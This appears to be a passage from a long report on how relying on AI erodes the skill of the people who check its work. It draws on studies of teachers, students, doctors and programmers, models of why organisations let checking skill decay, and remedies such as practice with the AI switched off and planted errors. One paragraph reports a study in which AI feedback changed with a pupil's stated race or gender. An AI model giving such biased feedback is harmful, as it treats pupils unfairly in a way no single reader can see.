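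The experiment measured teachers' deference, not any loss of skill. The teachers had a list showing which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so they needed little subject knowledge to work out the fair mark. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment shows how much the AI label added to the effect of a wrong suggestion, but not the total effect. Ordinary marking is also less clear-cut, and teachers have more at stake in it than in an online survey.

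Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted harsh AI marks mainly because strictness made the AI seem competent. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the supposed colleague as more able than the AI, even when the mark was harsh. The label most clearly affected teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that the team is developing training to help teachers question AI. The team will need to test whether it works, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training does not prevent automation bias.

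Suggested marks can also improve a teacher's judgement. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), expert markers who saw an AI's scores and explanations raised their agreement score from 0.71 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI alone scored 0.73, so the experts and AI did better together than either did separately. Novice markers improved too. In a university course with 354 students, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) found that feedback prepared with AI's help improved essay revisions by 0.5 standard deviations.

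Other systems save time by giving the teacher only a small share of the work to check. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Miliou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that marks short answers and refers those it marks with low confidence to a person. In a test on 180 answers, it referred 29 (16.1 percent), which included 75 percent of the large marking errors. A teacher would not have read the other 151 answers, which contained the remaining quarter of the large errors.

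A teacher who checks only the marks an AI flags as doubtful would learn less about the class, even if all the other marks were right. An AI trained on thousands of examples of a particular wrong answer will mark it wrong with great confidence, so the teacher may never see that nine pupils made the same mistake. The system would need to report common mistakes as well as doubtful marks.

Selecting doubtful cases also works better for some tasks than others. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found it efficient and effective for structured questions with one right answer. For work that needs overall judgement, it was little better than picking answers at random, so a person has to mark everything or review the marks afterwards. A school can't safely rely on another school's tests of AI marking, because *Machine–human agreement in marking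 undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement depends on the model, the prompt and the institution.

Education Week (2026) reports on a study in which AI feedback changed with a pupil's stated race or gender. A teacher can't see this bias by reading one pupil's feedback, which may seem sensible on its own. To detect it, someone has to submit the same essay with different descriptions of the pupil and compare the feedback.

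A fair mark may also depend on things the AI doesn't know. The Greek teachers mentioned pupils who had been ill, had learning difficulties or had missed lessons because a teacher was absent. Such knowledge can make marking fairer, but it can also let a teacher's prejudices affect the mark. A trial registered as *Teacher Biases and AI* is designed to measure whether AI reduces or increases differences in marks for identical work under different names.

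### Whether teachers lose skill

The claim that AI makes teachers worse at planning and marking has been argued more often than tested, and the English, Turkish and Greek studies all measured other things. Evidence about AI users in general has a similar gap. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, note that early studies found short-term differences in reasoning and recall but did not establish a decline that lasts after people stop using AI.

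Another registered study, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, would add the comparison that the Greek experiment lacked. Teachers would mark work with no AI suggestion, with a suggested grade, or with a suggested grade and reasons, and some suggestions would be wrong. This would measure the full effect of a wrong suggestion on the grades teachers give. But a single online survey can't show whether years of AI use have weakened a teacher's judgement.

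To measure how using AI affects teachers' ability to check its work, researchers could randomly assign some schools to use AI for planning and marking and others to wait two years. They would test teachers without AI at the start and once a year afterwards. Teachers would mark unfamiliar work for which a panel had already agreed fair marks, and look for errors planted in lesson plans, including activities unsuited to the class described. They would also predict which questions their own pupils would get wrong in a coming test.

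If the teachers who used AI fell behind on the unfamiliar work and lesson plans, they would probably have lost skill. If they fell behind only in predicting their own pupils' mistakes, they would have lost knowledge of their class, which a few weeks of marking by hand might restore. Newly qualified teachers would need a separate comparison because they may never have acquired the skill. The hardest part might be persuading teachers in the waiting schools not to use AI.

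### Pupils who will check AI's work later

Schools and universities also train the people who will check AI's work in other professions. These include medical trainees, as well as future accountants and engineers, who need school mathematics to notice an implausible figure.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another used a version designed to protect learning, which gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions, and a third had only textbooks and notes.

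During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the designed tutor scored 127 percent higher. Once the researchers took the AI away, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had it. Pupils with the designed tutor largely avoided this loss, but their advantage in practice did not carry over to unaided work. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much both groups had learned.

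Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from ordinary chatbots. They gave 211 undergraduates at a US college up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students could use AI in half the sessions. Everyone then took a test without AI. About a week later, the researchers gave them an unannounced second test and essay.

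Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. On the second test, a week later, they scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More students in the AI group than in the other group broke the rules on the first test. Excluding rule-breakers lowers the first-test gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them. Nobody appears to have broken the rules on the second test.

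The students who had AI do the writing for them, probably only about seven, submitted much better essays at first but had no advantage a week later. Who falls into this group depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the conversations. Contractor and Reyes put 32 percent of AI users in it in the July 2026 version of the paper, when a language model did the sorting, and 9 percent in the October version, when a research assistant did.

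Students also chose how to use the AI, which raises the same problem as with the programmers who learned Trio. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that avoid this problem by randomly steering learners towards different uses of the same tool. In four of them, including the one by Bastani and colleagues, learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests when the tool or its instructions encouraged them to do the thinking themselves. The other two showed no clear gain.

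Time spent working may explain why ordinary chatbots helped students in one trial and did harm elsewhere. The American undergraduates had a fixed period and used nearly all of it whether or not they had AI. At home, pupils can use AI to finish sooner. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months and found that adopting AI raised homework scores by 18 percent and cut homework time by 30 percent, but monthly exam scores had fallen by 20 percent within six months.

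Suppose AI raised the amount pupils learned per minute by 10 percent, but they spent 30 percent less time on homework. They would learn 23 percent less overall (1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77). In line with this explanation, Contractor and Reyes report that the Chinese losses were concentrated among the pupils who finished fastest, and that AI users who took as long as other pupils scored as well as they did. However, the Chinese pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, and some may have started using it because they were already losing interest in school.

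In a university course on mathematical proofs, researchers gave a randomly chosen half of 153 students earlier access to AI help. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that these students scored 2.56 points higher than the others on homework but did about the same on a midterm exam without AI (70.0 against 71.5). Earlier access did not clearly help or harm what students could do alone, although their homework marks suggested an improvement.

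The best evidence that AI can improve unaided work comes from a trial by Li and colleagues, which covered 7,200 students in 55 university classes, most of them technical, between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use their instructor's AI tools at once and which would wait a term. On exams without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations in a comparison of classes and 0.32 in a comparison of students. The plausible range for the class comparison is 0.02 to 0.51, so the true gain could be very small or quite large.

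Most of these instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, which is also good preparation for checking someone else's work. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best, and the exams did not specifically measure how well students find errors in AI output. The instructors had technical support from the research team, which an ordinary school may be unable to provide.

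## Why an organisation may let checking skill fall

The Finnish accounting company did not notice its staff losing their knowledge of depreciation. An organisation could also foresee such a loss and accept it, because it must pay for practice continually but may seldom need the skill. Several researchers published mathematical models of this choice in 2026. Most of the figures below are calculations from numbers the modellers chose, not measurements of real organisations.

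### The detection model

Gan and Gan model an organisation that checks work with both people and an automated checker. At the payments company, faulty changes show more signs of trouble on average than sound ones, but some sound changes show as many signs as faulty ones. A stricter programmer therefore catches more faults but also rejects more sound changes.

Signal detection theory combines the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in a *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

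d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. Someone who rejects half of all changes at random has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate that are both 50%, so their d′ is 0.

In one of Gan and Gan's examples, reviewers catch 50.0 percent of errors without the checker and wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases. Their d′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. With the checker, they catch 91.1 percent of errors and still wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases. Since z(91.1%) is about 1.348, their d′ rises to 1.348 − (−1.645), or 2.993.

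If the sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up:

d′² = baseline + human skill + automated checker

The baseline is what people with no training in the task could detect. In the example, its d′² is 0.25, enough to catch about 13 percent of errors. Without the checker, the reviewers' d′² is 2.71 (1.645 squared), so their skill accounts for the 2.46 above the baseline. With the checker, d′² rises to 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25.

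This sum overstates how well people and the checker do together if both tend to miss the same errors. It also assumes that reviewers fully use the checker's evidence, but the doctors who received wrong advice often deferred to it.

### Why a better checker makes skill worth less

The organisation in the model decides how much routine work to keep for practice and how much training to buy. Skill fades by 15 percent per period without either. The organisation foresees this loss and bears the full cost of every error it misses. Its checker is out of action 20 percent of the time, usually for several periods in a row. The organisation chooses whatever minimises the combined cost of practice, training and errors.

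Gan and Gan calculated the result for three checkers of different quality, each of which fails after a long spell of working normally.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill (d′² units) | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
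| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker catches nearly everything while the checker works, and little more than untrained people would when it first fails.

This happens because a better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled reviewers to catch. If reviewers with 2.46 units of skill gain one more unit, they catch about 110 more errors in every 1,000 with no checker and about 67 more with the weakest checker. With the strongest checker they catch only one more, because together they were already catching 996. The extra skill costs the same to build in each case, so an organisation with a very good checker pays for less of it, even though the skill is just as useful during a breakdown.

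This model includes no competitors, and the organisation can't pass the harm to anyone else. It also isn't making a mistake by its own standards. Over a long period that includes both normal working and breakdowns, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the best checker and 15.0 percent with the weakest. During breakdowns alone, it misses 41.3 percent with the best checker and 23.0 percent with the weakest. A company that can refund a double charge might reasonably accept more missed errors during breakdowns in return for fewer overall.

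The table may make recovery look too easy, because its new training takes effect in the next period. Gan and Gan give a separate example in which skill fades by 10 percent per period and new training first helps in the fourth period after a breakdown begins. Staff who start with exactly the skill they need would have only 73 percent of it by the last period before the training helps. To meet the requirement throughout, they would have to start with 1.372 times the skill they need.

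When breakdowns tend to last, the organisation also has more reason to train after the checker fails than before. A first unit of skill is then worth 4.38 during a breakdown, compared with 1.98 while the checker is working, because another period without the checker is likely. If each period's breakdown is independent of the last, the unit is worth the same in both cases.

### When the result holds

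Gan and Gan prove that a better checker reduces investment in skill if either the organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate above 2.28 percent or the checker detects at least half of the errors using only the baseline evidence.

Outside these conditions, a better checker can make human skill more valuable. Suppose an organisation can wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of sound cases, and its evidence is weak. Most errors then look too ordinary to reject. A little more evidence from the checker brings many of them close to the threshold for rejection, where a skilled reviewer could supply the rest. At that false-alarm rate, the checker and the reviewer make each other more valuable when they jointly catch between about 4 and 28 percent of errors. Few organisations would rely on a checking process that poor, so the exception probably matters little in practice.

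The proof also assumes that human skill adds something while the checker is working. If people mattered only during breakdowns, a better checker would not by itself reduce the value of their skill, although one that broke down less often would. Some tools depend on an expert to interpret their output, which would make skill and software complements. Gan and Gan suggest testing for this by measuring reviewers' results in d′². If a checker improves skilled reviewers' results more than novices', the model may not apply.

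### The cost of a minimum standard

An organisation could instead commit to catching at least half of all errors even when the checker fails. Gan and Gan calculated how much this would add to its costs, in the model's arbitrary units. Each organisation starts with enough skill to meet this standard.

| Checker | Lowest cost per period without a standard | Extra cost of the standard if the organisation bears all the harm | Extra cost if it bears 30% of the harm |
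|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 1.835 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 | 0.117 |
| Most informative | 0.701 | 0.106 | 0.190 |

For an organisation that bears all the harm, the standard adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, the standard raises the total cost by about 15 percent, to 0.807, which is still well below the cost of using the intermediate checker. So the organisation can afford both the best checker and the standard, but it will not choose the standard if it only wants to minimise its expected costs.

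To meet a stricter standard of catching 90 percent of errors without the checker, reviewers would need 8.31 units of skill, about 3.4 times what the organisation with the intermediate checker keeps. Accepting more false alarms could make up part of the difference. If reviewers with the best checker wrongly flagged 20 percent of sound cases during a breakdown instead of 5 percent, they would catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start instead of 21.5 percent. The payments company could do this by delaying many more changes until the scanner was working again.

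A fixed standard also protects an organisation that has misjudged how often its checker will fail. Serious breakdowns are rare, so the organisation can learn little about their frequency from its own records. Errors may also be more frequent than usual during a breakdown, for instance when one software change both disables the scanner and introduces faults. An organisation that assumed a constant error rate would then have kept too little skill.

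The last column of the table describes an organisation whose customers, patients or insurers bear most of the harm. With the intermediate checker, it keeps 0.57 units of skill and catches 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 2.46 units and 50 percent for an organisation that bears all the harm. That is nearly as bad as the result when an organisation that bears all the harm uses the best checker. Stronger liability would correct the loss of skill that occurs because others bear the harm, but an organisation that paid for every error would still let skill fall after buying a better checker.

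### Managers with short horizons

Competition could still make the loss of skill worse if it leads managers to care mainly about the next few quarters. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who chooses how heavily a worker uses AI. In the model, using AI raises output immediately but reduces practice, which gradually lowers the worker's skill.

In the simplest version of Caosun and Aral's model, a small amount of AI use that eventually lowers a worker's output by one unit does so gradually, because skill adjusts at a rate of 30 percent a year. A decision-maker who discounts the future at 10 percent a year values that loss at only 0.75 units today, which is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1). They will adopt a tool that immediately adds 0.8 units, although the worker eventually produces 0.2 units less than before. Caosun and Aral call this *steady-state loss*, which the decision-maker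 foresees and accepts for the early gains.

A manager who expects to leave in about three years discounts the future at 33 percent a year and values the same loss at 0.48. That manager would therefore adopt a tool that adds only 0.6, which a worker planning a ten-year career would reject. In Caosun and Aral's example, which uses a fuller version of the model, the manager sets AI use at 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the worker would choose 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 75 percent of its potential under the manager's choice and 86 percent under the worker's. If the difference between their planning horizons is large enough, the worker can end up worse off over a career than without AI.

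These results depend on the assumption that using AI always reduces skill. The university AI tools that improved students' unaided exam scores do not fit that assumption. The model shows what would follow if competition shortened an organisation's planning horizon, as it might at a company that scores its programmers' AI use every quarter. It does not show that competition has this effect, because it includes no rival firms. Workers can also put short-term output ahead of skill if their promotion depends on this quarter's output.

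In the model, beginners fare worse when AI can do the work about equally well whoever uses it. They gain most from such a tool, so they use it most and practise least. In one example, workers who start below about a third of their potential skill eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above that level reach their full potential. This result resembles never-skilling and gives some theoretical support to IStructE's advice to keep AI tools from junior engineers until they understand the process.

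Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They assume that skill grows with effort and that people put in less effort when they have AI. More assistance helps anyone whose skill stays the same, but it can leave so few people highly skilled that average productivity falls. This model has no competing firms either.

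### Rivals that sell the same product

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model competing firms and find that more competition leads to more automation. Their result concerns lost demand, not lost skill. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all of the saved wages. The worker then has less to spend on what the industry sells, but the firm bears only its share of the lost sales.

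In one of their examples, automating a task saves 70 percent of a wage and costs the industry 35 percent of a wage in sales. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and gain 35 percent of a wage overall. One of seven equal firms would bear only a seventh of the loss, or 5 percent, and gain 65 percent. Each further task is harder to automate, so the firm eventually stops, but only after automating almost twice as much as the seven would choose together. Each firm does better by automating even though all seven can foresee the result.

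The result depends on displaced workers losing income they do not recover elsewhere. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the same reasoning would imply that firms automate too little.

This gives theoretical support to the first step of the four-step argument, since rivals push one another to automate further. It has no bearing on the third and fourth steps, because AI in the basic model does each task as well as a person, so there are no errors to catch. None of these models combines competition for customers with a loss of checking skill.

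### Rivals that hire the same staff

Firms also compete for workers, and the models do connect this kind of competition to skill. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), AI outperforms the worker when it works but sometimes fails, leaving the worker to do the task alone. A firm can keep workers in practice by giving them some of the work, which lowers output now but preserves skill for later.

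Workers need more practice as AI becomes more reliable, because they get fewer chances to handle its failures. At the learning and forgetting rates in Singh and colleagues' examples, a firm whose AI fails 40 percent of the time must route 60 percent of the work through its workers to keep their skill steady. That share rises to 86 percent at a 10 percent failure rate and 98 percent at a 1 percent failure rate. The exact figures depend on the assumption that people learn partly from failures, but they quantify Bainbridge's point that the most reliable systems may need the most training for workers.

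In a model by Singh and colleagues, a firm whose workers cannot leave keeps its least skilled people most involved, since they are the cheapest to bring up to a useful standard. Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm and let workers choose between the two. Both firms pay the same wage for the same skill, and workers keep their skill when they move. After workers have had a chance to move, the firms share the later profit equally, whichever of them provided the practice. A firm that trains someone therefore pays the whole cost and expects half the return.

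If workers care little about what a job teaches them, two firms will both give them less practice than a single firm would. The two firms can also choose different amounts of practice. In one example, one firm keeps its workers fully involved and earns 7.465 per worker. The other gives its workers no practice, free-rides on the practice the first firm provides, and earns 7.732 per worker, about 3.6 percent more.

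Competition for staff can also help preserve skill. Workers who care a great deal about learning prefer a firm that lets them practise, so a firm that cannot offer higher pay may attract them by offering practice. In the model, this favours people whose skill is already close to the AI's, because involving them reduces output less and raises their future wages more. Novices may still get little practice, even though they would benefit most from it.

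These results assume standard pay and skills that workers can take to other employers. Singh and colleagues report that their main results also held when firms could offer bonuses. But a hospital or software firm whose staff rarely leave, or whose work depends on knowledge of its own systems, would keep more of the return on training than in the model.

### Who pays to train the next experts

Singh and colleagues start from the economist Gary Becker's classic 1962 explanation. If a skill is useful to every employer, rivals will bid up a trained worker's pay until it matches what the worker produces. An employer that pays for the training gets nothing back, so trainees have to pay for it by accepting lower wages while they learn.

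A junior programmer could in principle accept lower pay in return for time to write payment code by hand. Before AI, that practice also produced code the company needed. If AI can now write the code faster and better, the company gives up more output for each hour of practice, so the junior would have to accept a larger pay cut. Pay scales may not allow that, and the junior may not be able to afford it.

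In Singh and colleagues' model, when workers can change jobs, a more capable AI leads firms to involve them more, which gives them more practice. This is because the model assumes that people learn faster when the AI is further ahead of them. That assumption might hold for a tool that explains its reasoning, but the programmers who handed the Trio exercises to an assistant learned little from its better code.

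Caosun and Aral point to a wider problem that their model leaves out. If many firms let the same skill fade at once, fewer experienced people remain to teach it, and no single firm has a reason to prevent this. If staff move freely among ten similar firms, a firm that trains a reviewer might expect about a tenth of the benefit. The payments company can hire an experienced reviewer instead of training one, but only while some other company still trains them.

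Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. The main assumption is that people become experts only by doing work without AI and answering for the result, and that AI displaces this work. As AI covers more tasks, juniors have fewer left that can teach them to become seniors. The firm then stops producing its own experts unless it deliberately gives juniors some of the work that AI cannot do.

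In the main version of this model, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it runs short of seniors. The loss reaches 1.5 percent by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050. The firm's capacity to do work that AI does not cover falls much sooner and further. These dates depend on guesses about how fast AI takes over expert tasks, a rate Catrinescu treats as the model's least certain number. The order of events is more informative than the dates, because it shows that a firm watching only its output would notice the problem years after it had stopped training successors.

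Catrinescu also estimates that workers paid 93 percent of the cost of building the expertise that AI now replaces in a typical team, which fits Becker's account. Future workers have less reason to make the same investment if they expect AI to take over the skill before they have earned back the cost.

Some evidence suggests that fewer people are starting careers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Catrinescu cites US payroll data in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in these occupations was 19 percent lower by June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The data don't measure skill, and the European Central Bank and the OECD mostly attribute young people's difficulties to other causes. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts direct AI well because they spent their careers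 training their judgement, and that AI now lets others skip that training.

### Why the skill may not come back

People may not relearn a skill if AI becomes worse or more expensive, though a firm might expect them to. Lambiotte (2026) models this possibility in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. Each person in the model works with or without AI and tends to copy people who earn more. People who work without AI earn according to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1 and grows with practice. Those who work with AI all earn the same amount, and their skill fades.

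In Lambiotte's model, a population of experts takes up AI only if its value exceeds that of expert work, which is 1. But once everyone relies on AI and has lost the skill, a person who gives it up gains almost nothing at first. Others have no reason to follow, and the person may go back to AI before regaining much skill. With the model's standard settings, the population returns to unaided work only if the value of AI falls below 0.32. Between those two values, the population stays as it is, whether expert or dependent on AI.

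The speed of relearning determines whether a population can return from dependence. Doubling that speed raises the lower threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting doesn't change either threshold, but it affects how easily a population between them becomes dependent.

A temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can therefore have a lasting effect. In a version of the model where people occasionally switch at random, Lambiotte raised the value of AI from 0.6 to 1.2 and later returned it to 0.6. Assuming people reconsider their use of AI once a week, about 16 weeks at the higher value was enough to leave the population dependent. The 16 weeks are not a forecast, because skills in this example adapt in about five weeks, much faster than most professional skills.

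The outcome also depends on who has the remaining skill, so two populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. In one set of simulations, skill among people who worked without AI was about three times as effective at bringing about a return as the same amount among AI users, whose skill was still fading.

Lambiotte's result depends on people copying whoever earns more today without considering how much skill they have lost. The model leaves out employers, who could pay people to relearn. The Finnish accounting company did roughly that, but it had no choice because its program was gone. A company that could still use its AI would have to pay for relearning while its rivals carried on as before.

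## Ways to keep checking skill in practice

Operators of American nuclear reactors have to practise even if their employers don't think it is worth the money, because their licences depend on it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who works fewer must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction before returning to the job. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, so the operator also catches up on the state of the plant.

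An operator could work the minimum shifts on quiet days, mostly watching automatic systems, and get little practice at handling problems, much as a pilot can log landings without flying by hand for long. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore also requires a continuing training programme with a written examination and an annual operating test. It lists 27 exercises, including a loss of coolant, a failed instrument and a malfunction in an automatic control system. Operators repeat twelve of them every year and the rest every two years, and can use a simulator for those they don't perform at the plant. The regulator can approve a different programme, and senior operators get credit for directing an exercise without touching the controls.

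The rules show that an industry can run such a system for decades, but they don't show how much skill it preserves. All operators face the same minimum, so there is no obvious comparison group with less practice.

A similar rule would reduce output more in other professions. Reactor operators still run the reactor themselves, so most presumably meet the shift requirement through their normal work. A programmer whose company uses AI for nearly all its code would have to set aside time to code by hand. Seven 8-hour shifts are 56 hours, or about 11 percent of a 520-hour quarter. If AI makes programmers four times as productive, as Anthropic's research staff estimated, an hour of coding by hand produces a quarter of what an hour with AI does, so the company would lose about 8 percent of its output. Better AI would increase this loss only slightly, since it can't exceed the 11 percent of time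 spent on practice.

A software firm could set aside 8 percent in a good year, but would be tempted to stop when a rival released its product first. US nuclear plants don't face this temptation because their American competitors have to follow the same rules.

Gan and Gan suggest that other organisations adopt a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set the minimum by the share of errors that reviewers must be able to catch, not by hours. A reviewer who can maintain that skill with two hours of unaided checking a week would then need to do only two, so the rule would take less time to follow.

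### Practice with the AI switched off

Some hospitals have begun to set their own rules for AI use. At the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, staff must be able to do a task without AI before they use an AI tool for it, according to Distilinfo's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. The hospital system Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before trainees get it, according to Dyrda's *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (2026).

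Both rules are partly aimed at never-skilling. They protect less against deskilling, because a doctor who could read a scan unaided in 2026 may no longer be able to in 2030. To guard against that, the Brooklyn hospital would have to repeat the requirement every year or two and test people instead of relying on what they report about their own skills.

Doctors proposed continued practice without AI in letters to the journal about the Polish colonoscopy study, and Budzyń and colleagues replied. Van de Sande and colleagues recommended regular periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled. They also wanted hospitals to audit doctors' results with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov suggested AI-off sessions for trainees, formal assessments, and extra teaching on easily missed flat growths. They noted that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy and other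 professional bodies were already writing guidelines for training with AI, but had little evidence to base them on.

The colonoscopy studies offer only mixed support for AI-off practice, and neither tested it as a remedy. The Polish doctors still did almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule as practice, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused that fall, working without it on some days is not enough. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, but their unaided results did not decline.

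Feedback may matter more than the number of sessions without AI. A doctor who overlooks a polyp on an AI-off day usually never finds out, so learns nothing from it. A hospital could leave the AI running on a second screen that only a colleague can see. Before the examination ended, the colleague would point out anything the doctor had missed, so the patient would keep most of the benefit of the AI.

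Losing that benefit is the main drawback of switching the AI off. At the average rates in the trials that Zhou cites, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 100 practice procedures than they would with AI. The true number may be lower, since Budzyń and colleagues point out that many observational studies found no benefit from AI.

Simulation avoids the risk to patients. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that someone has to check, task by task, whether designed exercises reproduce the range of cases people meet at work. For example, the Air France pilots' simulator exercise had followed a known scenario.

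A hospital could probably keep running a few sessions a month with AI turned off even if nearby hospitals did not, because patients rarely choose a hospital by how fast it reads scans. Lack of staff is a bigger obstacle than competition. An issue brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, tells hospital leaders that using AI well takes deliberate planning and investment in education. A short-staffed department will find both hard to provide.

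### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also practise during ordinary work by recording their own judgment before they see the AI's. A radiologist writes down a diagnosis and then looks at the AI's. The programmer at the payments company notes where a change might charge someone twice and then opens the scanner's report.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that professionals record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, because people who see a machine's decision first are more likely to agree with it. The organisation can study these records later. Each case also becomes a small test of unaided performance that requires nothing beyond the time the judgement takes.

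The idea is an example of a *cognitive forcing function*, a technique that makes people think as they make a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To trust or to think* (2021) that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI. According to Mitchell and colleagues, early evidence also suggests that people are less fond of systems that use them.

Later experiments with doctors suggest that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice helps only partly. The dermatology physicians in the trial by Chanda and colleagues did this, and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the chatbot contradicted them. Nobody in that trial saw the advice first, so it can't show how much committing first helped. The traffic-light signals that Qazi and colleagues tested raised doctors' scores, but may not have made the doctors use their own judgement much.

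Committing first seems more promising as a way of learning. Most of the university AI tools that raised unaided exam scores in the trial by Li and colleagues worked this way, although the trial did not test that feature separately.

The extra time needed depends on how much of the work the reviewer does before seeing the AI's output. A programmer can list the likely faults in a change in a minute, but writing the change by hand first would cancel out the time the AI saved. A firm could ask programmers to write only a random tenth of changes by hand first. In breast screening, a programme that uses AI as the second reader gets the practice with almost no extra time, provided the human reader decides before seeing the AI's result. The human reader still interprets every image unaided, and the programme still saves part of the second reader's time.

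Mitchell and colleagues list many other proposals, some for companies that build AI agents and some for organisations that use them. The table shows six of these proposals and the problem each seems best suited to.

| Proposal | How it works | Problem it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Delay and choice | The reviewer decides whether and when to see the AI's output | Automation bias, and some loss of practice |
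| Reasoning prompts | The system asks questions such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind | Automation bias |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a whole unit of work and shows all the changes together | Lost situation awareness |
| Rotation | Staff alternate between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of a task | Deskilling and fatigue |
| Role separation | The person who approves the output does not benefit from its approval | Reluctance to reject |
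| Changed incentives | Managers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and reward good checking | Too little time to check |

Only some of these measures maintain skill. A prompt or a better display can help reviewers use the knowledge they have, but it will do little for someone who never learned how payments fail. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also call for regular exercises in which people do the underlying task without AI. Theirs is a position paper that draws on earlier research, so it doesn't show how well the combination works with AI agents.

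Competition could weaken the proposals that depend on software companies. If users dislike being slowed down, a developer whose agent stops to ask awkward questions may lose customers to one whose agent doesn't. Employers can more easily change their own incentives, and doing so may save them money. Meta and Amazon stopped rewarding token use without a law requiring it.

### Planted errors

These measures are of little use if nobody knows whether reviewers still find errors. Airport security checks this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. Screeners get regular practice at spotting something that almost never appears in real luggage, and the airport learns what share of the inserted weapons they catch.

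A payments company could test a programmer's checking by planting a fault that charges customers twice in a change it had otherwise verified. It would need a reliable way to stop the change from reaching customers if the programmer approved it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that someone who misses an error could take a break, move to other work or retrain.

They also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might learn to recognise planted errors or reject anything that looks slightly odd, so a firm would have to vary the errors and count false alarms. Even then, as Gan and Gan note, the results apply only to the kinds of error the firm planted.

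Gan and Gan propose a fuller test, in which the organisation chooses an error it must be able to catch and gathers new cases, some faulty and some sound, for which it knows the right answers. Reviewers judge such cases with and without the automated checker, and the organisation also scores the checker alone. It then converts each result to d′², a measure of detection that can be added across independent sources of evidence.

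In their example, the reviewers and the checker should together reach 8.96 and catch 91 percent of errors. If they reached only 7.00, they would catch about 84 percent, and about 2 units of the checker's evidence would be wasted. Either the reviewers and the checker tend to miss the same errors, or the reviewers don't use the checker's evidence well, perhaps because they defer to it even when they know better. The checker could also cause some of the shortfall by showing only "pass" or "fail" and not how confident it is.

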